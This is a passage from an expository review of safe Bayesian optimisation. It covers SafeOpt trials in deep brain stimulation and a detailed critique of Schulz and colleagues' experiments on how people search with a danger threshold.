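The team also limited each increase in voltage, because the version of SafeOpt that relies on confidence bounds alone can expand aggressively. If a contact had caused no side effects, the search could raise the voltage by at most 1 volt. After a mild side effect the limit was 0.5 volts, and after a moderate or severe one the search could go no higher at that contact. These limits applied when only one contact was active, and the team used different ones for more complex combinations.

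The safe search tested 17.7 settings on average before it stopped, compared with 15.1 when a clinician set the limits. An earlier method that worked through a fixed grid needed 25.2 in a different group of patients. Tremor at the best automated settings was statistically comparable to tremor at the settings expert clinicians had found for the same patients before the study. Of the seven patients in the safe search, three preferred the new setting, one preferred the old one and three had no preference.

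Sarikhani and colleagues consider the procedure safe and effective at avoiding side effects, but the Gaussian process was not solely responsible for this. Clinicians also raise the voltage in steps and watch for side effects, and the rule about voltage increases would have given much of the same protection without any model. A trial that used only this rule with some patients and the full algorithm with others could show what the model adds.

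The evidence that tremor was comparable is also weak, because a study of seven patients can easily miss a real difference. Across both versions of the search, two patients had more tremor at the automated setting than at their usual one, probably because they shook most when writing and drawing spirals, which the automated session didn't test. As with the drone, the algorithm did well on what it measured but missed a problem the measurement didn't cover.

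Tremor suits this kind of search because it responds quickly enough that the team waited only ten seconds after each change before measuring. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge found that standard Bayesian optimisation performs poorly when the effects are small compared with the noise, which they say is true of most applications in neurology and psychiatry. A safe search in those applications would need many more measurements per setting, both to detect the benefit and to certify that the next setting is safe.

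### What a search without violations can prove

The safety guarantee limits the probability that a search contains any unsafe trial, so researchers testing it have to count searches, not trials. The 564 trials on one patient are a single search and all relied on the same model. If that model had suited the patient unusually well, all 564 trials would have been safer.

Suppose each search has a probability p of containing at least one violation, independently of the others. The chance that n searches in a row contain none is

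$$(1-p)^n.$$

Researchers need 59 searches without a violation to rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a p above 5 per cent, where p is the chance that a search contains a violation. If p were 5 per cent, the chance of 59 clean searches in a row would be just under 5 per cent. Ruling out a p above 1 per cent takes 299 clean searches, and a single clean search rules out only values above 95 per cent. If the 16 safe studies in the review had each run one search without a violation, together they would have ruled out values above 17 per cent. But the race-car study did report violations, and the quadrotor crashed when the team relied on the score alone.

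Hardware experiments are too expensive to repeat hundreds of times, but repeating them more than is usual would help. Stenger and colleagues note that researchers often evaluate control and robotics methods on individual case studies, which makes it hard to tell whether a method works beyond one task. They recommend running each method several times and suggest reporting the number of violations when there are safety limits.

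It is also hard to measure on real systems how much the safety rule slows the search. Running an unconstrained search for comparison would risk flying the quadrotor with unstable gains or giving a patient the highest current. The pendulum experiments with GoSafe could include such a comparison because a falling pole did little harm. Among the patient trials, the tremor study comes closest, with 17.7 settings for the safe search and 15.1 for the ordinary one. However, the two groups were mostly different patients, and the team also changed the rule for choosing the next setting. The ordinary search was also kept within safe limits that a clinician had already found.

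Researchers usually can't check whether a safe search found the best setting, because that would mean trying the others. *Real-time Bayesian optimization of deep brain stimulation for personalized cognitive control enhancement* describes such a check in rats. An algorithm adjusted the amplitude of brain stimulation to make six rats react faster. In separate sessions, the researchers tried amplitudes across the whole range, and the best ones were comparable to those the algorithm had found. With a patient, the safety rule could forbid the highest amplitudes in that range.

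The searches were also small. The quadrotor experiments tuned two settings at a time, the tremor study tuned a voltage and a choice of four contacts, and most of the 110 studies in the review tuned fewer than ten parameters. The spinal cord study had far more possible patterns and needed hundreds of trials.

Every search also began from a setting that there was already good reason to trust. The drone had a stable controller, and the patients with tremor had used their stimulators for at least six months. Stenger and colleagues mention simulation as another source of starting points, citing work on a two-legged robot. The starting point also affects how much a search gains. The drone's first controller performed poorly, which left plenty of room for improvement. But experts had already chosen the patients' settings, and on average the algorithm only matched them.

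## People searching a line with a danger threshold

Online games are easy to repeat hundreds of times, unlike trials on drones or patients. In the first of two experiments, Schulz and colleagues had 61 people play nine threshold rounds each, for a total of 549 searches. The worst that could happen to a player was a smaller bonus.

### The game

The researchers recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Each participant saw a slider with 21 positions, from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.5, and a red line that marked the danger threshold. The output at each position was the height of a hidden curve plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. For every round, the researchers drew a new curve from a Gaussian process and scaled it so that its highest point was between 9 and 10, because a maximum of exactly 10 would have been too easy to guess.

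Each round began with one result already on the screen, from a position picked at random among those with outputs above the danger threshold. The participant then had up to ten choices and collected the output of each. An output below the threshold ended the round, and the participant earned nothing for that choice. Before starting, everyone played an example round and had to answer four questions about the rules correctly.

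It is less clear how the bonus was calculated. Participants were told to maximise the sum of the outputs in a round, and the bonus was $0.09 per point, up to about $1. But ten trials with an average output of 6 would earn 60 points in a single round, worth $5.40, so the bonus must have depended on some kind of average. If trials lost to an early end didn't count as zeros in that average, losing a round cost the participant very little money.

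The threshold differed between six groups of about ten people. In the first group, 55 per cent of the positions fell below it, in the second 60 per cent, and so on up to 80 per cent. That left nine or ten safe positions in the first group and about four in the last. The researchers didn't tell participants which group they were in.

### Scores, survival and distance

Ignoring noise, someone choosing positions at random would average 1.8 choices per round in the lowest-risk group and 1.25 in the highest-risk group, including the choice that ended the round. Participants lasted 2.9 standard deviations longer than chance, and their mean score of 6.21 was 1.57 standard deviations above chance.

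Outputs also rose during a round, with an average correlation of 0.2 between trial number and output. The researchers interpret this as learning, but part of the rise could come from some rounds ending early. Rounds that started high above the line were less likely to end early, so they made up a larger share of the late trials. This would raise the average output in late trials even if nobody had learned anything.

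Participants moved in small steps, with consecutive choices 2.8 standard deviations closer together than random choices would have been.

The level of risk had no detectable effect on the mean score (correlation 0.06) or the distance moved (correlation −0.08). Schulz and colleagues suggest that people may become equally cautious whenever there is a threshold, or that they may have stayed so close to safe positions that the height of the threshold hardly mattered.

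With 61 people, though, these correlations are imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about −0.19 to 0.31 for the first and −0.33 to 0.17 for the second, so a moderate effect can't be ruled out. Equal scores also don't mean that the groups searched equally well. The first result always came from a safe position, which meant one of the best 20 per cent of positions for the highest-risk group and one of the best 45 per cent for the lowest-risk group. People in the riskier groups therefore started with better results but ended up with about the same average.

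### Were certified inputs more popular?

The researchers worked out how SafeOpt would have classified the 21 inputs before each choice, given the same results. They fitted a Gaussian process whose settings matched the game, then used β = 3 to determine which inputs were certified, which were maximisers (possibly the best) and which were expanders (able to certify further inputs). They then used logistic regression to estimate how much each label changed the odds that a participant would choose an input.

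The coefficients in the 2018 article are 0.85 for certified inputs, 0.82 for maximisers and −0.44 for expanders. Each one is a change in the logarithm of the odds. Being certified therefore multiplied the odds by e^0.85, or 2.3, and being a maximiser multiplied them by another 2.3. Being an expander multiplied them by 0.64. Together with the intercept of −3.71, the coefficients give these probabilities for a typical participant:

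| Input | Log-odds | Chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Not certified | −3.71 | 2.4% |
| Certified only | −2.86 | 5.4% |
| Certified and an expander | −3.30 | 3.6% |
| Certified and a maximiser | −2.04 | 11.5% |
| Certified, a maximiser and an expander | −2.48 | 7.7% |

A random choice among 21 inputs would give each a 4.8 per cent chance of being chosen. Participants favoured inputs that were both safe and possibly the best, but they tended not to choose inputs that would have shown them which others were safe. SafeOpt favours those inputs early in a search, when it uses most of its trials at the edge of the set certified as safe.

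The avoidance of expanders is the least certain of the three effects. Its standard error is 0.20, so the true factor could be from about 0.43 to 0.95. The coefficients for certified inputs and maximisers have standard errors of 0.24 and 0.23, so the data don't show which mattered more.

The regression also doesn't show why people chose certified inputs. The certified set always surrounds inputs that have already given good results, so a participant who moved the slider only a little each time, out of habit or to save effort, would choose many certified inputs without thinking about safety. The regression also treats the 21 inputs as 21 separate yes-or-no decisions, although a participant could choose only one per trial, so the percentages in the table are only approximate.

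### Two ways of learning and four ways of choosing

In the second analysis, the researchers tried to predict each choice by combining a model of learning from results with a rule for choosing. They tested every combination of two learning models and four rules.

One learning model was Gaussian process regression, which uses each result to update its predictions for nearby inputs. The other learns about each input separately. It begins with the same mean m and variance v for every input. When an input gives a result y, the model updates that input alone:

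$$G = \frac{v}{v+\sigma_n^2}, \qquad m \leftarrow m + G\,(y-m), \qquad v \leftarrow (1-G)\,v.$$

The researchers set the initial variance to 5. Suppose the initial mean is also 5, the noise variance is 1 and the first result is 8. Then G is 0.83, the mean for that input rises to 7.5 and its variance falls to 0.83. The means and variances for the other 20 inputs, including the immediate neighbours, don't change.

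Two of the choice rules, the upper confidence bound rule and the probability-of-improvement rule, came from research on search without a threshold. The other two were cautious versions of them. The lower confidence bound rule subtracts the uncertainty instead of adding it, so it avoids inputs with uncertain outputs. The probability-of-safety rule replaces the best output so far with the danger threshold h, so it favors the inputs whose outputs are most likely to be above h.

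To see how the rules differ, suppose the threshold is 5 and the best output so far is 7. Input A has a predicted output of 6 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and input B has a predicted output of 9 with a standard deviation of 2.

| Rule | Value of an input | A | B | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper confidence bound, β = 0.5 | μ + βσ | 6.1 | 10.0 | B |
| Probability of improvement | Φ((μ − f⁺)/σ) | 0.00 | 0.84 | B |
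| Lower confidence bound, β = 0.5 | μ − βσ | 5.9 | 8.0 | B |
| Probability of safety | Φ((μ − h)/σ) | 1.00 | 0.98 | A |

The lower confidence bound rule would also prefer A if β were above 1.67. But of the four rules, only the probability-of-safety rule uses the position of the red line. Under this rule, a high predicted output counts only to the extent that it makes an input safer.

People don't always choose the input with the highest value, so the models turn values into probabilities. If q(x) is the value that a rule gives to input x, the probability of choosing x is

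$$p(x) = \frac{\exp\big(q(x)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{x'} \exp\big(q(x')/\tau\big)}.$$

The temperature τ sets how random the choices are. For each participant, the researchers estimated τ and the model's other settings from all rounds except one, predicted the choices in the remaining round, and repeated this until they had predicted every round. Extra settings improve a model's result on this test only if they help predict rounds that weren't used to estimate them.

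Each model received a score on a scale where 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means perfect prediction. A score of 0.3 would mean that the model typically gave a 12 per cent chance to the input the participant chose, compared with 4.8 per cent for a guess.

The probability-of-safety rule predicted choices better than the other three rules whichever learning model it was combined with, by 0.80 standard deviations with the Gaussian process and 0.73 with separate learning. The comparison is also evidence against the idea that people simply chose the input with the highest predicted output. Both confidence bound rules do almost exactly that when β is 0.007, the lowest value allowed, and both predicted choices less well than the probability-of-safety rule.

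With the Gaussian process, the winning rule had a median temperature (τ) of 0.097. At this value, the model is about 170 times as likely to choose a certainly safe input as one with a 50 per cent chance of being safe. But it is only 1.3 times as likely to choose input A as input B, because their probabilities of safety are 1.00 and 0.98. The model therefore describes someone who almost never chooses risky inputs and picks nearly at random among the safe ones.

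### Did people generalise?

With the probability-of-safety rule, separate learning predicted participants' choices as well as the Gaussian process did. Averaged over all four rules, separate learning was slightly better, by 0.30 standard deviations. These results fit poorly with the view that people use similarity between neighbouring inputs to judge what is safe. Schulz and colleagues link them to the short distances people moved, which left little generalisation to detect.

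Repeated choices are probably part of the explanation. Suppose the red line is at 6 in the earlier example of separate learning. The input that gave 8 then has a 95 per cent chance of being safe, and every other input has a 33 per cent chance. With a temperature of 0.1, the model gives the input that gave 8 a 96 per cent chance of being chosen again. It can therefore predict a cautious person's repeats very well, even though it can't predict which new input that person will try next.

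A tie between the two models is also weak evidence against generalisation. Wu and colleagues tested this kind of comparison for their own experiment on a line, which had no threshold. They simulated 81 people who searched with the Gaussian process model, then fitted both learning models to the simulated choices. The Gaussian process predicted best for 41 and separate learning for 40, although all 81 had been generalising. When the simulated people learned about each tile separately, the separate model predicted best for 71. These simulations suggest that people who generalise would produce roughly a tie, while separate learners should produce a clear win for the separate model. However, the simulated people used the upper confidence bound rule and generalised over short distances, so the same may not hold for threshold rounds.

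The estimates of how far people generalised are also odd, because the median was well above the true value. In search without a threshold, people's estimates had been too short, and the article itself concludes that participants did not generalise far. The median estimate was 4.43 in the paper's own units, compared with a true value of 1. In the units used for length-scales so far, that is 1.49 compared with 0.71. Participants behaved as if outputs at neighbouring slider positions had a correlation of 0.95, when the true figure was 0.78. For positions one full unit apart, the figures were 0.80 and 0.37.

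These findings could both hold if the estimated length-scale reflects more than beliefs about similarity. Under the probability-of-safety rule, a step to an untried neighbour fits the model only if the neighbour looks safe, and a longer length-scale makes it look safer. If people moved to neighbours partly out of habit, those moves would still count as generalisation in the model.

Participants with longer estimated length-scales also scored worse, with a correlation of −0.36. Schulz and colleagues think this reflects the game's two aims, since participants had to generalise to find better inputs but often had to stay close to known ones to be safe.

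A simpler possibility is that most participants' length-scale estimates were already too long, so a longer estimate was a bigger error. Schulz (2018), in *Précis for "Towards a unifying theory of generalization"*, reports that in simulations of search without a threshold, searchers who overestimated the length-scale kept getting poor results, whereas those who underestimated it caught up over time. With a threshold, overestimating the length-scale also makes unsafe inputs look safe.

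The correlation doesn't prove that generalising lowered anyone's score, though, because the researchers estimated the length-scales from the same choices that determined the scores. A participant who made bold jumps for any reason would lose rounds early and could also end up with a long estimated length-scale. Worry could be one such reason. *Exploring the Unexplored*, a later study of a similar task with added risks, links worry to a stronger preference for novel options.

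The researchers also simulated the game with the winning rule, using the Gaussian process and each participant's estimated settings. The simulated players' scores followed a similar course over the trials but were somewhat lower than people's, and people completed all ten trials more often. The rule was therefore less safe than the people it was fitted to, even though it selects inputs only for safety. A length-scale that was too long could explain this, because the simulated players would then treat inputs as safe that the real participants avoided.

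### Two reports on the same people

Schulz and colleagues published an earlier report on this experiment in 2016. Its number of participants, number of women and average age match those in the 2018 article, but the results of the first analysis differ.

| | 2016 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient for certified inputs (standard error) | 1.57 (0.06) | 0.85 (0.24) |
| Coefficient for maximisers | 1.72 (0.05) | 0.82 (0.23) |
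| Coefficient for expanders | 0.12 (0.05) | −0.44 (0.20) |
| Share of inputs below the line | 50% on average | 55% to 80%, depending on the group |
| Correlation between outputs one unit apart | 0.61 | 0.37 |

The 2016 coefficients and intercept give a certified maximiser that isn't an expander a 28 per cent chance of being chosen, compared with 11.5 per cent using the 2018 values. The 2016 report treats the expander coefficient as not significant, although at 2.4 standard errors from zero it would pass the usual 5 per cent test. Both versions report that people did not favour expanders, but only the 2018 version supports the stronger claim that people avoided them.

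The 2018 article doesn't explain the changes. The journal's reviewers can't have prompted them, because Schulz and colleagues had already reported the new coefficients in a preprint that appeared the day the journal received the article. A possible cause is a change to the threshold or the length-scale, shown in the last two rows of the table, since both determine which inputs count as certified. If the researchers corrected either one between the two analyses, many inputs would have been labeled differently.

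The labels may have been sensitive to such details. If the model used a prior variance and a noise variance of 1, as in the reports' formulas, and the threshold was at the prior mean, a single result would have to be 4.2 standard deviations above the threshold for the model to classify even the tested input as safe.

The researchers must also have changed how they measured survival. In 2016, they compared the lengths of all 549 rounds with chance and found a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations. In 2018, they first averaged each person's nine rounds. This could at most triple the standardised difference, to about 0.66, but the article reports 2.9, so they presumably also calculated the chance level differently.

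Both reports contain what looks like a misprint in the definition of an expander. They count how many new inputs an optimistic result at x would certify, and call x an expander if

$$g_t(x) \ge 0.$$

A count can't be negative, so this condition would make every certified input an expander. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, which uses the same version of SafeOpt, requires the count to be greater than zero. The researchers probably required this in their calculations too, because the regression could not have estimated separate coefficients for certified inputs and expanders if the two had been identical.

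### First safe, then best

The main conclusion of the 2016 report was that people first check whether an input is safe and then look for the best of the safe ones. This came from a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that a computer selects to predict choices as closely as possible. The tree could use the probability that an input was safe, the probability that it would beat the best one so far, and the probability that it would safely expand the certified set. The resulting tree had two steps:

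1. If the probability of safety is below 99 per cent, ignore the input.
2. Otherwise, choose it if the probability of improvement is above 5 per cent.

The probability of expansion did not appear in the tree. Schulz and colleagues suggest that ten trials may have been too few for expansion to seem worthwhile, or that people were afraid of falling below the danger threshold.

The earlier example had one noiseless result of 2 at input 0 and a threshold of 0. An input 0.5 away passes both steps, with a 99.99 per cent chance of being safe and a 31 per cent chance of improvement. An input 1 away fails the first step because its chance of being safe is only 94 per cent. An input whose output is known to be exactly 1 would pass the first step but fail the second, because 1 is below 2.

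The 2018 article leaves out the two-step tree but doesn't show that it was wrong. None of the article's four rules has two steps, so it never tested the tree against the probability-of-safety rule. That rule resembles the tree's first step on its own, and the regression still showed that people favoured maximisers, which the first step can't explain. The missing second step might also partly explain why the simulated players scored lower than people.

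The evidence for the tree itself is limited, however, because the 2016 report describes how well it fitted the choices it was built from and doesn't test it on new rounds. The order of its steps is also weak evidence of the order in which people think, because the same inputs pass both tests whichever comes first. A fairer test would add a two-step rule to the 2018 comparison and check whether it predicts the held-out rounds better than the probability of safety alone. The rule would discard every input with less than a 99 per cent chance of being safe, then favour the most promising of the rest.

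## The same people with and without a threshold

Every round on the line had a danger threshold, so that experiment can't show whether the threshold made people cautious. In Schulz and colleagues' second experiment, 62 participants, again from Mechanical Turk, each played five rounds with a threshold and five without, in mixed order.

### The grid game

Participants clicked on tiles in an 11 by 11 grid, up to ten times per round. Outputs ranged from 0 to 100, nearby tiles had similar outputs, and every round used a new function. Each round began with one tile already open, picked at random from those with outputs above 50. An output below 50 ended a threshold round immediately but only meant fewer points in a free round. A label on the screen showed participants which kind of round they were playing.

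The two reports on this experiment use "safe" in opposite ways. The 2016 report uses it for rounds with a threshold, while the 2018 article uses it for rounds without one and calls those with a threshold "risky". The reports also describe the grid differently, as 21 by 21 tiles in 2016 and 11 by 11 in 2018, although the participants were evidently the same.

The noise had a standard deviation of 1, a hundredth of the output range, compared with a tenth on the line, so someone who kept clicking the open tile would almost always survive. If outputs are spread evenly from 0 to 100, that person would average about 750 points per round, while random clicks in a free round would average 500.

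The smoothness of the functions is less clear. The article gives a length-scale of 1 (in the units used here) and coordinates from 0 to 1. Taken literally, these values would give neighbouring tiles a correlation of 0.995 and opposite corners one of 0.37, making the whole grid a gentle slope. If the researchers measured distance in tiles instead, the correlation between neighbours was 0.61, and one would expect an output of about 65 next to an open tile worth 75.

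### Certified tiles and the choice rule

As in the one-dimensional task, the researchers estimated how much each of SafeOpt's three labels changed the log-odds of a choice. They fitted the two kinds of round separately in 2016 but together in 2018, when they let only the effect of certification differ between them.

| Coefficient | 2016, free | 2016, threshold | 2018, free | 2018, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
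| Certified | 1.35 | 2.11 | 1.24 | 1.85 |
| Maximiser | 0.13 | 0.23 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Expander | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

In both reports, certification mattered most, it mattered more under a threshold, and people cared little about expanders. But being a maximiser multiplied a tile's odds by at most 1.3 according to the 2016 coefficients, and by 3.2 according to the 2018 coefficients.

With the 2018 intercept of −5.17, a certified maximiser that isn't an expander has a 10.3 per cent chance of being clicked in a threshold round and a 5.9 per cent chance in a free round. An uncertified tile has a 0.6 per cent chance in both, compared with 0.8 per cent under random clicking. The two certification coefficients differ by 0.61, with a standard error of 0.06.

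On the log-odds scale, about two thirds of the preference for certified tiles remained in the free rounds, where a low output carried no penalty. Schulz and colleagues suggested in 2016 that participants had learned in threshold rounds to think of outputs below 50 as bad and carried this over. That may be right, but certified tiles also have high predicted outputs, so anyone who wants points will favour them. This could also explain much of the preference for certified inputs on the line. A group that played only free rounds would help to separate the two explanations, because its members would have no threshold rounds to learn from.

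Part of the difference between the rounds may also be an artefact. Free rounds always ran for ten clicks, so they include more late trials, when the certified set is probably larger because more results are in. Suppose a person chooses a certified tile 80 per cent of the time in both kinds of round. Each certified tile has an 8 per cent chance of being chosen if there are 10 of them, and a 4 per cent chance if there are 20. The coefficient for certification would then fall by about 0.8 even though the person was equally cautious. The observed drop was 0.61. Comparing the same trial numbers would reduce this problem but not remove it if the sets still differed in size.

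The researchers also repeated their comparison of learning models and choice rules. In threshold rounds, the probability-of-safety rule predicted choices better than the other three rules, by 0.43 standard deviations. In free rounds, the rules did not differ significantly when combined with the Gaussian process. Schulz and colleagues conclude that people adapted their choice rule to the threshold. This is plausible, but the article doesn't test whether the rule's advantage was larger in threshold rounds than in free ones, which would be stronger evidence of a change than finding a significant difference in only one condition.

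The median temperature for the probability-of-safety rule with the Gaussian process was 0.11 in threshold rounds and 0.27 in free rounds, a difference of 0.52 standard deviations. At 0.11, the model is about 94 times as likely to click a certainly safe tile as one with an even chance of being safe, compared with about six times as likely at 0.27.

The temperatures show that safety predicted people's clicks better when there was a threshold, but a higher temperature doesn't necessarily mean that people clicked more randomly. The probability-of-safety rule ignores how far above 50 an output might be, so a person who always chose the highest predicted output would look partly random under this rule. The models' predictions were also better in threshold rounds in general, by 1.23 standard deviations.

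The 2016 decision tree for the grid had one step, ignoring any tile with less than an 80 per cent chance of being safe. The tree for the line used a 99 per cent cut-off, followed by a check for possible improvement. A player who always clicked tiles exactly at the cut-off would complete ten trials 90 per cent of the time on the line but only 11 per cent on the grid. Schulz and colleagues attribute the grid's simpler tree to the task being harder.

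### Why scores were higher in threshold rounds

Participants scored 1.24 standard deviations higher in threshold rounds than in free rounds. This surprised the researchers, since a rule that only removes options shouldn't help a good searcher.

It can raise an average without helping anyone, though. Suppose outputs are spread evenly from 0 to 100, there is no noise, and a player clicks at random. In a free round, the average output is 50 and ten clicks earn 500 points. In a threshold round, each click has an even chance of ending the round, so the expected number of clicks that survive is

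$$\frac12+\frac14+\dots+\frac{1}{2^{10}}\approx 1.$$

The surviving outputs lie between 50 and 100, which raises the player's average from 50 to 75, but the expected total drops from 500 to about 75.

Whether this truncation shows up in the scores depends on which outputs the researchers counted.

| Outputs counted in the average | Random player's average in a threshold round |
|---|---|
| Only those of at least 50 | 75 |
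| Also the one that ended the round, at its real value | 50 |
| Also the one that ended the round, as zero | 37.5 |
| All ten trials, with zeros for those lost | 7.5 |

The 2016 report used the first method and explains that random players average higher in threshold rounds because scores below 50 were not allowed. The 2018 article doesn't give its method, but it was very likely not the last one. Outputs in threshold rounds rose slightly with trial number (an average correlation of 0.10), and they would almost certainly have fallen if lost trials had counted as zeros.

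Another correlation suggests that lost trials were simply missing from the data. Within free rounds, the correlation between output and trial number was 0.02, so it was positive in both kinds of round. Across all rounds, it was −0.04 in the 2017 preprint. (The journal version prints 0.04 but keeps the negative test statistic, so the minus sign probably got lost.) Output can decline overall without declining in either kind of round, because the higher-scoring threshold rounds drop out. For example, if free rounds average 60 throughout and threshold rounds average 70, the overall average is 65 on the first trial and 63.3 once half the threshold rounds have ended. The correlation across all rounds wasn't significantly different from zero, so this is only weak evidence.

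Schulz and colleagues instead attribute the higher scores to people exploring more of the grid in free rounds. They note that the average output in these rounds dropped considerably from the open tile to the first click. But truncation could produce the same contrast between free and threshold rounds. Suppose everybody's first click is random in both. In free rounds, the average falls from 75 for the open tile to 50 for the first click. In threshold rounds, the first clicks that don't end the round average 75, so there is no drop. If the 2018 averages leave out the outputs that ended rounds, a drop in free rounds doesn't show that people behaved differently.

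Both explanations could be partly right. The regression suggests that people chose more cautiously under the threshold, and someone who stays near a good open tile will keep getting fairly good outputs. Comparing only the first click of each round would be cleaner, because no round has ended yet, as long as the average includes outputs below 50. Total points per round would also help, but neither report gives them. For example, if a free round averages 60 points over ten clicks, it earns 600, and a threshold round that averages 70 has to last 8.6 clicks to match that.

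The 2016 report compared people with random players separately for each kind of round, and this comparison reverses the ranking. The test statistics were 24.9 for free rounds and 9.3 for threshold rounds. If their degrees of freedom reflect the number of people, participants beat chance by about 3.5 standard deviations without a threshold and about 1.2 with one. The spread of scores may differ between the two kinds of round, so these numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, they aren't evidence that the threshold made anyone a better searcher.

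As on the line, early endings could also explain why outputs rose significantly during threshold rounds but not during free rounds. Suppose a player spends half the threshold rounds in an area where every output is 80, and the other half in an area where safe outputs are 60 and one click in five ends the round. Even if the player learns nothing, the average safe output rises from 71 on the first click to 78 on the tenth, because many of the lower-output rounds have ended by then.

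### Survival and distance in the two reports

The 2016 and 2018 reports disagree on whether people avoided the threshold for longer than chance. In 2016, participants did not complete more trials in threshold rounds than random players, and the estimate was very slightly below chance. In 2018, they avoided outputs below 50 for longer than chance, by 1.02 standard deviations. The 2018 article doesn't mention the earlier result. The 2016 test appears to have only five degrees of freedom, so the researchers must have averaged the data by something other than person. Averages over many people should have revealed an effect as large as the one in 2018, even in a small sample.

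The 2018 result fits better with the rest of the evidence, since people who favour certified tiles ought to survive longer than people who click at random. Chance is also easy to beat. With half the tiles unsafe, a random player lasts about two clicks, counting the one that ends the round, while clicking the open tile again and again would nearly always get a player through all ten.

The two reports differ on distance partly because they measure different distances. The 2016 report measures how far participants' clicks were from the tile that was open at the start, and finds them a little closer to it in threshold rounds, but gives no statistical test of this difference. The 2018 article reports that people generally explored much more locally than chance (by 2.34 standard deviations), but no more locally in threshold rounds than in free ones (a difference of 0.06 standard deviations). It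 measured locality in the first experiment by the distance between consecutive choices, and presumably did the same here.

Rounds that end early can distort both measures. A player who takes equal-length steps in random directions gradually drifts away from the start. The typical distance from the start averages about 2.2 steps over ten clicks and 1.5 over four. Participants would therefore have stayed closer to the start in threshold rounds even if they had moved in the same way.

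The distortion could hide real caution in the distance between consecutive clicks. The researchers suggest that people may have moved far from the open tile at first and searched locally later. Suppose that in free rounds the first step is 5 tiles long and the other nine are 2 tiles long, for an average of 2.3. In threshold rounds, a more cautious first step of 3 tiles, followed by three steps of 2 before the round ends, gives almost the same average, 2.25. So the 2018 result doesn't rule out that people took smaller steps when a bad output could end the round. The result is also hard to reconcile with wider exploration in free rounds unless something like this happened.

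The researchers also repeated their simulation of players who follow the probability-of-safety rule. In free rounds, the simulated scores followed people's almost perfectly. In threshold rounds, people completed all ten trials more often than the simulated players, as they had on the line. The simulated players' average fell after the start, then rose more steeply than people's and ended slightly higher. Schulz and colleagues take this to mean that the model explored more and benefited later. But fewer of the model's rounds lasted that long, and those that did had probably found good areas, so its late advantage may be another effect of rounds ending early.

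### Did learning stay the same?

The 2018 article's main conclusion is that people learn and generalise in a similar way with and without a threshold, and change only how they choose. On the grid, the Gaussian process predicted choices better than separate learning in both kinds of round, by 0.58 standard deviations with a threshold and 0.62 without. This is good evidence that people generalised in both, but it doesn't show that they generalised equally far. There was no such evidence on the line, where the two learning models tied.

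The article relies on estimated length-scales to compare the same people with and without a threshold. The estimates did not differ significantly between the two kinds of round (p = 0.51), and a person's estimate in one was correlated with their estimate in the other (r = 0.36).

Generalisation may have changed even though the difference was not significant. The estimated effect is 0.08 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval that reaches about 0.33. The advantage of the probability-of-safety rule, which the researchers treat as a real effect, was 0.43, with an interval that starts at about 0.17. These intervals overlap, so the change in generalisation could be as large as some plausible values for the rule's advantage.

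A Bayes factor is more informative here, because it can count in favour of there being no difference. For n people and a test statistic t, a common approximation is

$$\mathrm{BF}_{01}\approx\sqrt{n}\left(1+\frac{t^2}{n-1}\right)^{-n/2}.$$

With n = 62 and t = −0.66, this gives about 6, meaning the data are roughly six times as probable if the average length-scale stayed the same as if it changed by some unknown amount. This moderately supports the researchers' conclusion. But the approximation allows for changes of a standard deviation or more, so the result is stronger evidence against a large change than against a small one.

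The average could also stay the same while some people generalised further under a threshold and others less far. The correlation between people's estimates with and without a threshold was 0.36 (confidence interval 0.12 to 0.56), so one estimate accounts for only 13 per cent of the variation in the other. Much of the mismatch could be measurement error. When Goetmaeckers and colleagues compared estimates from odd and even rounds in the same forest, the correlation was as low as 0.28, even after a correction for halving the data. They had 480 clicks per person in each forest, while Schulz and colleagues had at most 50 in each kind of round. A correlation of 0.36 is about what one might see if nobody changed at all, but estimates this noisy would also miss many real changes.

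The comparison also depends on the choice rule. The researchers took both sets of length-scales from the model with the probability-of-safety rule, although that model was no better than the others in free rounds. If it describes free choices badly, the length-scales for those rounds may have shifted to compensate. The researchers could check this by re-estimating them with the upper confidence bound rule.

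Length-scale is also only one aspect of learning, and the model uses the same length-scale for good and bad results, though people might not. *Wide sensory filters underlie performance in memory-based discrimination and generalization*, a study of mice trained to tell a safe tone from a conditioned one, notes that animals often generalise more widely from negative stimuli than from positive ones. The grid game could hardly have detected this because an output below 50 ended a threshold round and the next round had a new function, so participants never made another choice based on the bad result.

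Another study gives some support to the idea that people keep their way of generalising while changing how they explore. In *Similarities and differences in spatial and non-spatial cognitive maps* (Wu, Schulz and colleagues, 2020), 129 people searched for rewards in two tasks, neither of which had a threshold. In one they moved around a grid, and in the other they changed the tilt and number of stripes of a pattern. People generalised to a similar extent in both, but with the patterns they were less drawn to uncertain options and chose more randomly. The tasks differed in material and not in danger, so the result may not extend to adding a threshold.

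That study also measured learning more directly. In the last round of each task, after 15 choices, participants estimated the rewards of ten untried options and rated their confidence. Schulz and colleagues inferred generalisation only from clicks, which depend on what people want to avoid as well as what they expect. If they had shown people the same few open tiles in rounds with and without a threshold, then asked for such estimates, they could have tested whether a threshold changes what people expect from an untried tile or only whether they are willing to click it.

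## Why people stay close to what they know

In both experiments with a danger threshold, people mostly chose inputs that were very likely to be safe and showed little interest in results that could show that other inputs were safe too. Whether this was a mistake depends on how much they stood to lose by crossing the threshold.

### How much risk is worth taking

Suppose a participant has ten trials left and knows an input that gives 60 points every time. An untried input has probability p of giving 90 points every time, and otherwise it fails. Staying with the known input earns 600 points.

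In a threshold round, a failure earns nothing and ends the round. The new input is worth trying if

$$900p > 600, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > 0.67.$$

In a free round, suppose a failure yields 20 points. The participant can then return to the known input for the other nine trials and finish with 560. The new input is now worth trying if

$$900p + 560(1-p) > 600, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > 0.12.$$

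Turning down an even chance of success is therefore sensible when there is a danger threshold, but a mistake when there is none. The size of the difference depends on how many trials remain.

| Trials left | Chance of success needed, threshold round | Chance of success needed, free round |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 12% |
| 5 | 67% | 21% |
| 2 | 67% | 40% |
| 1 | 67% | 57% |

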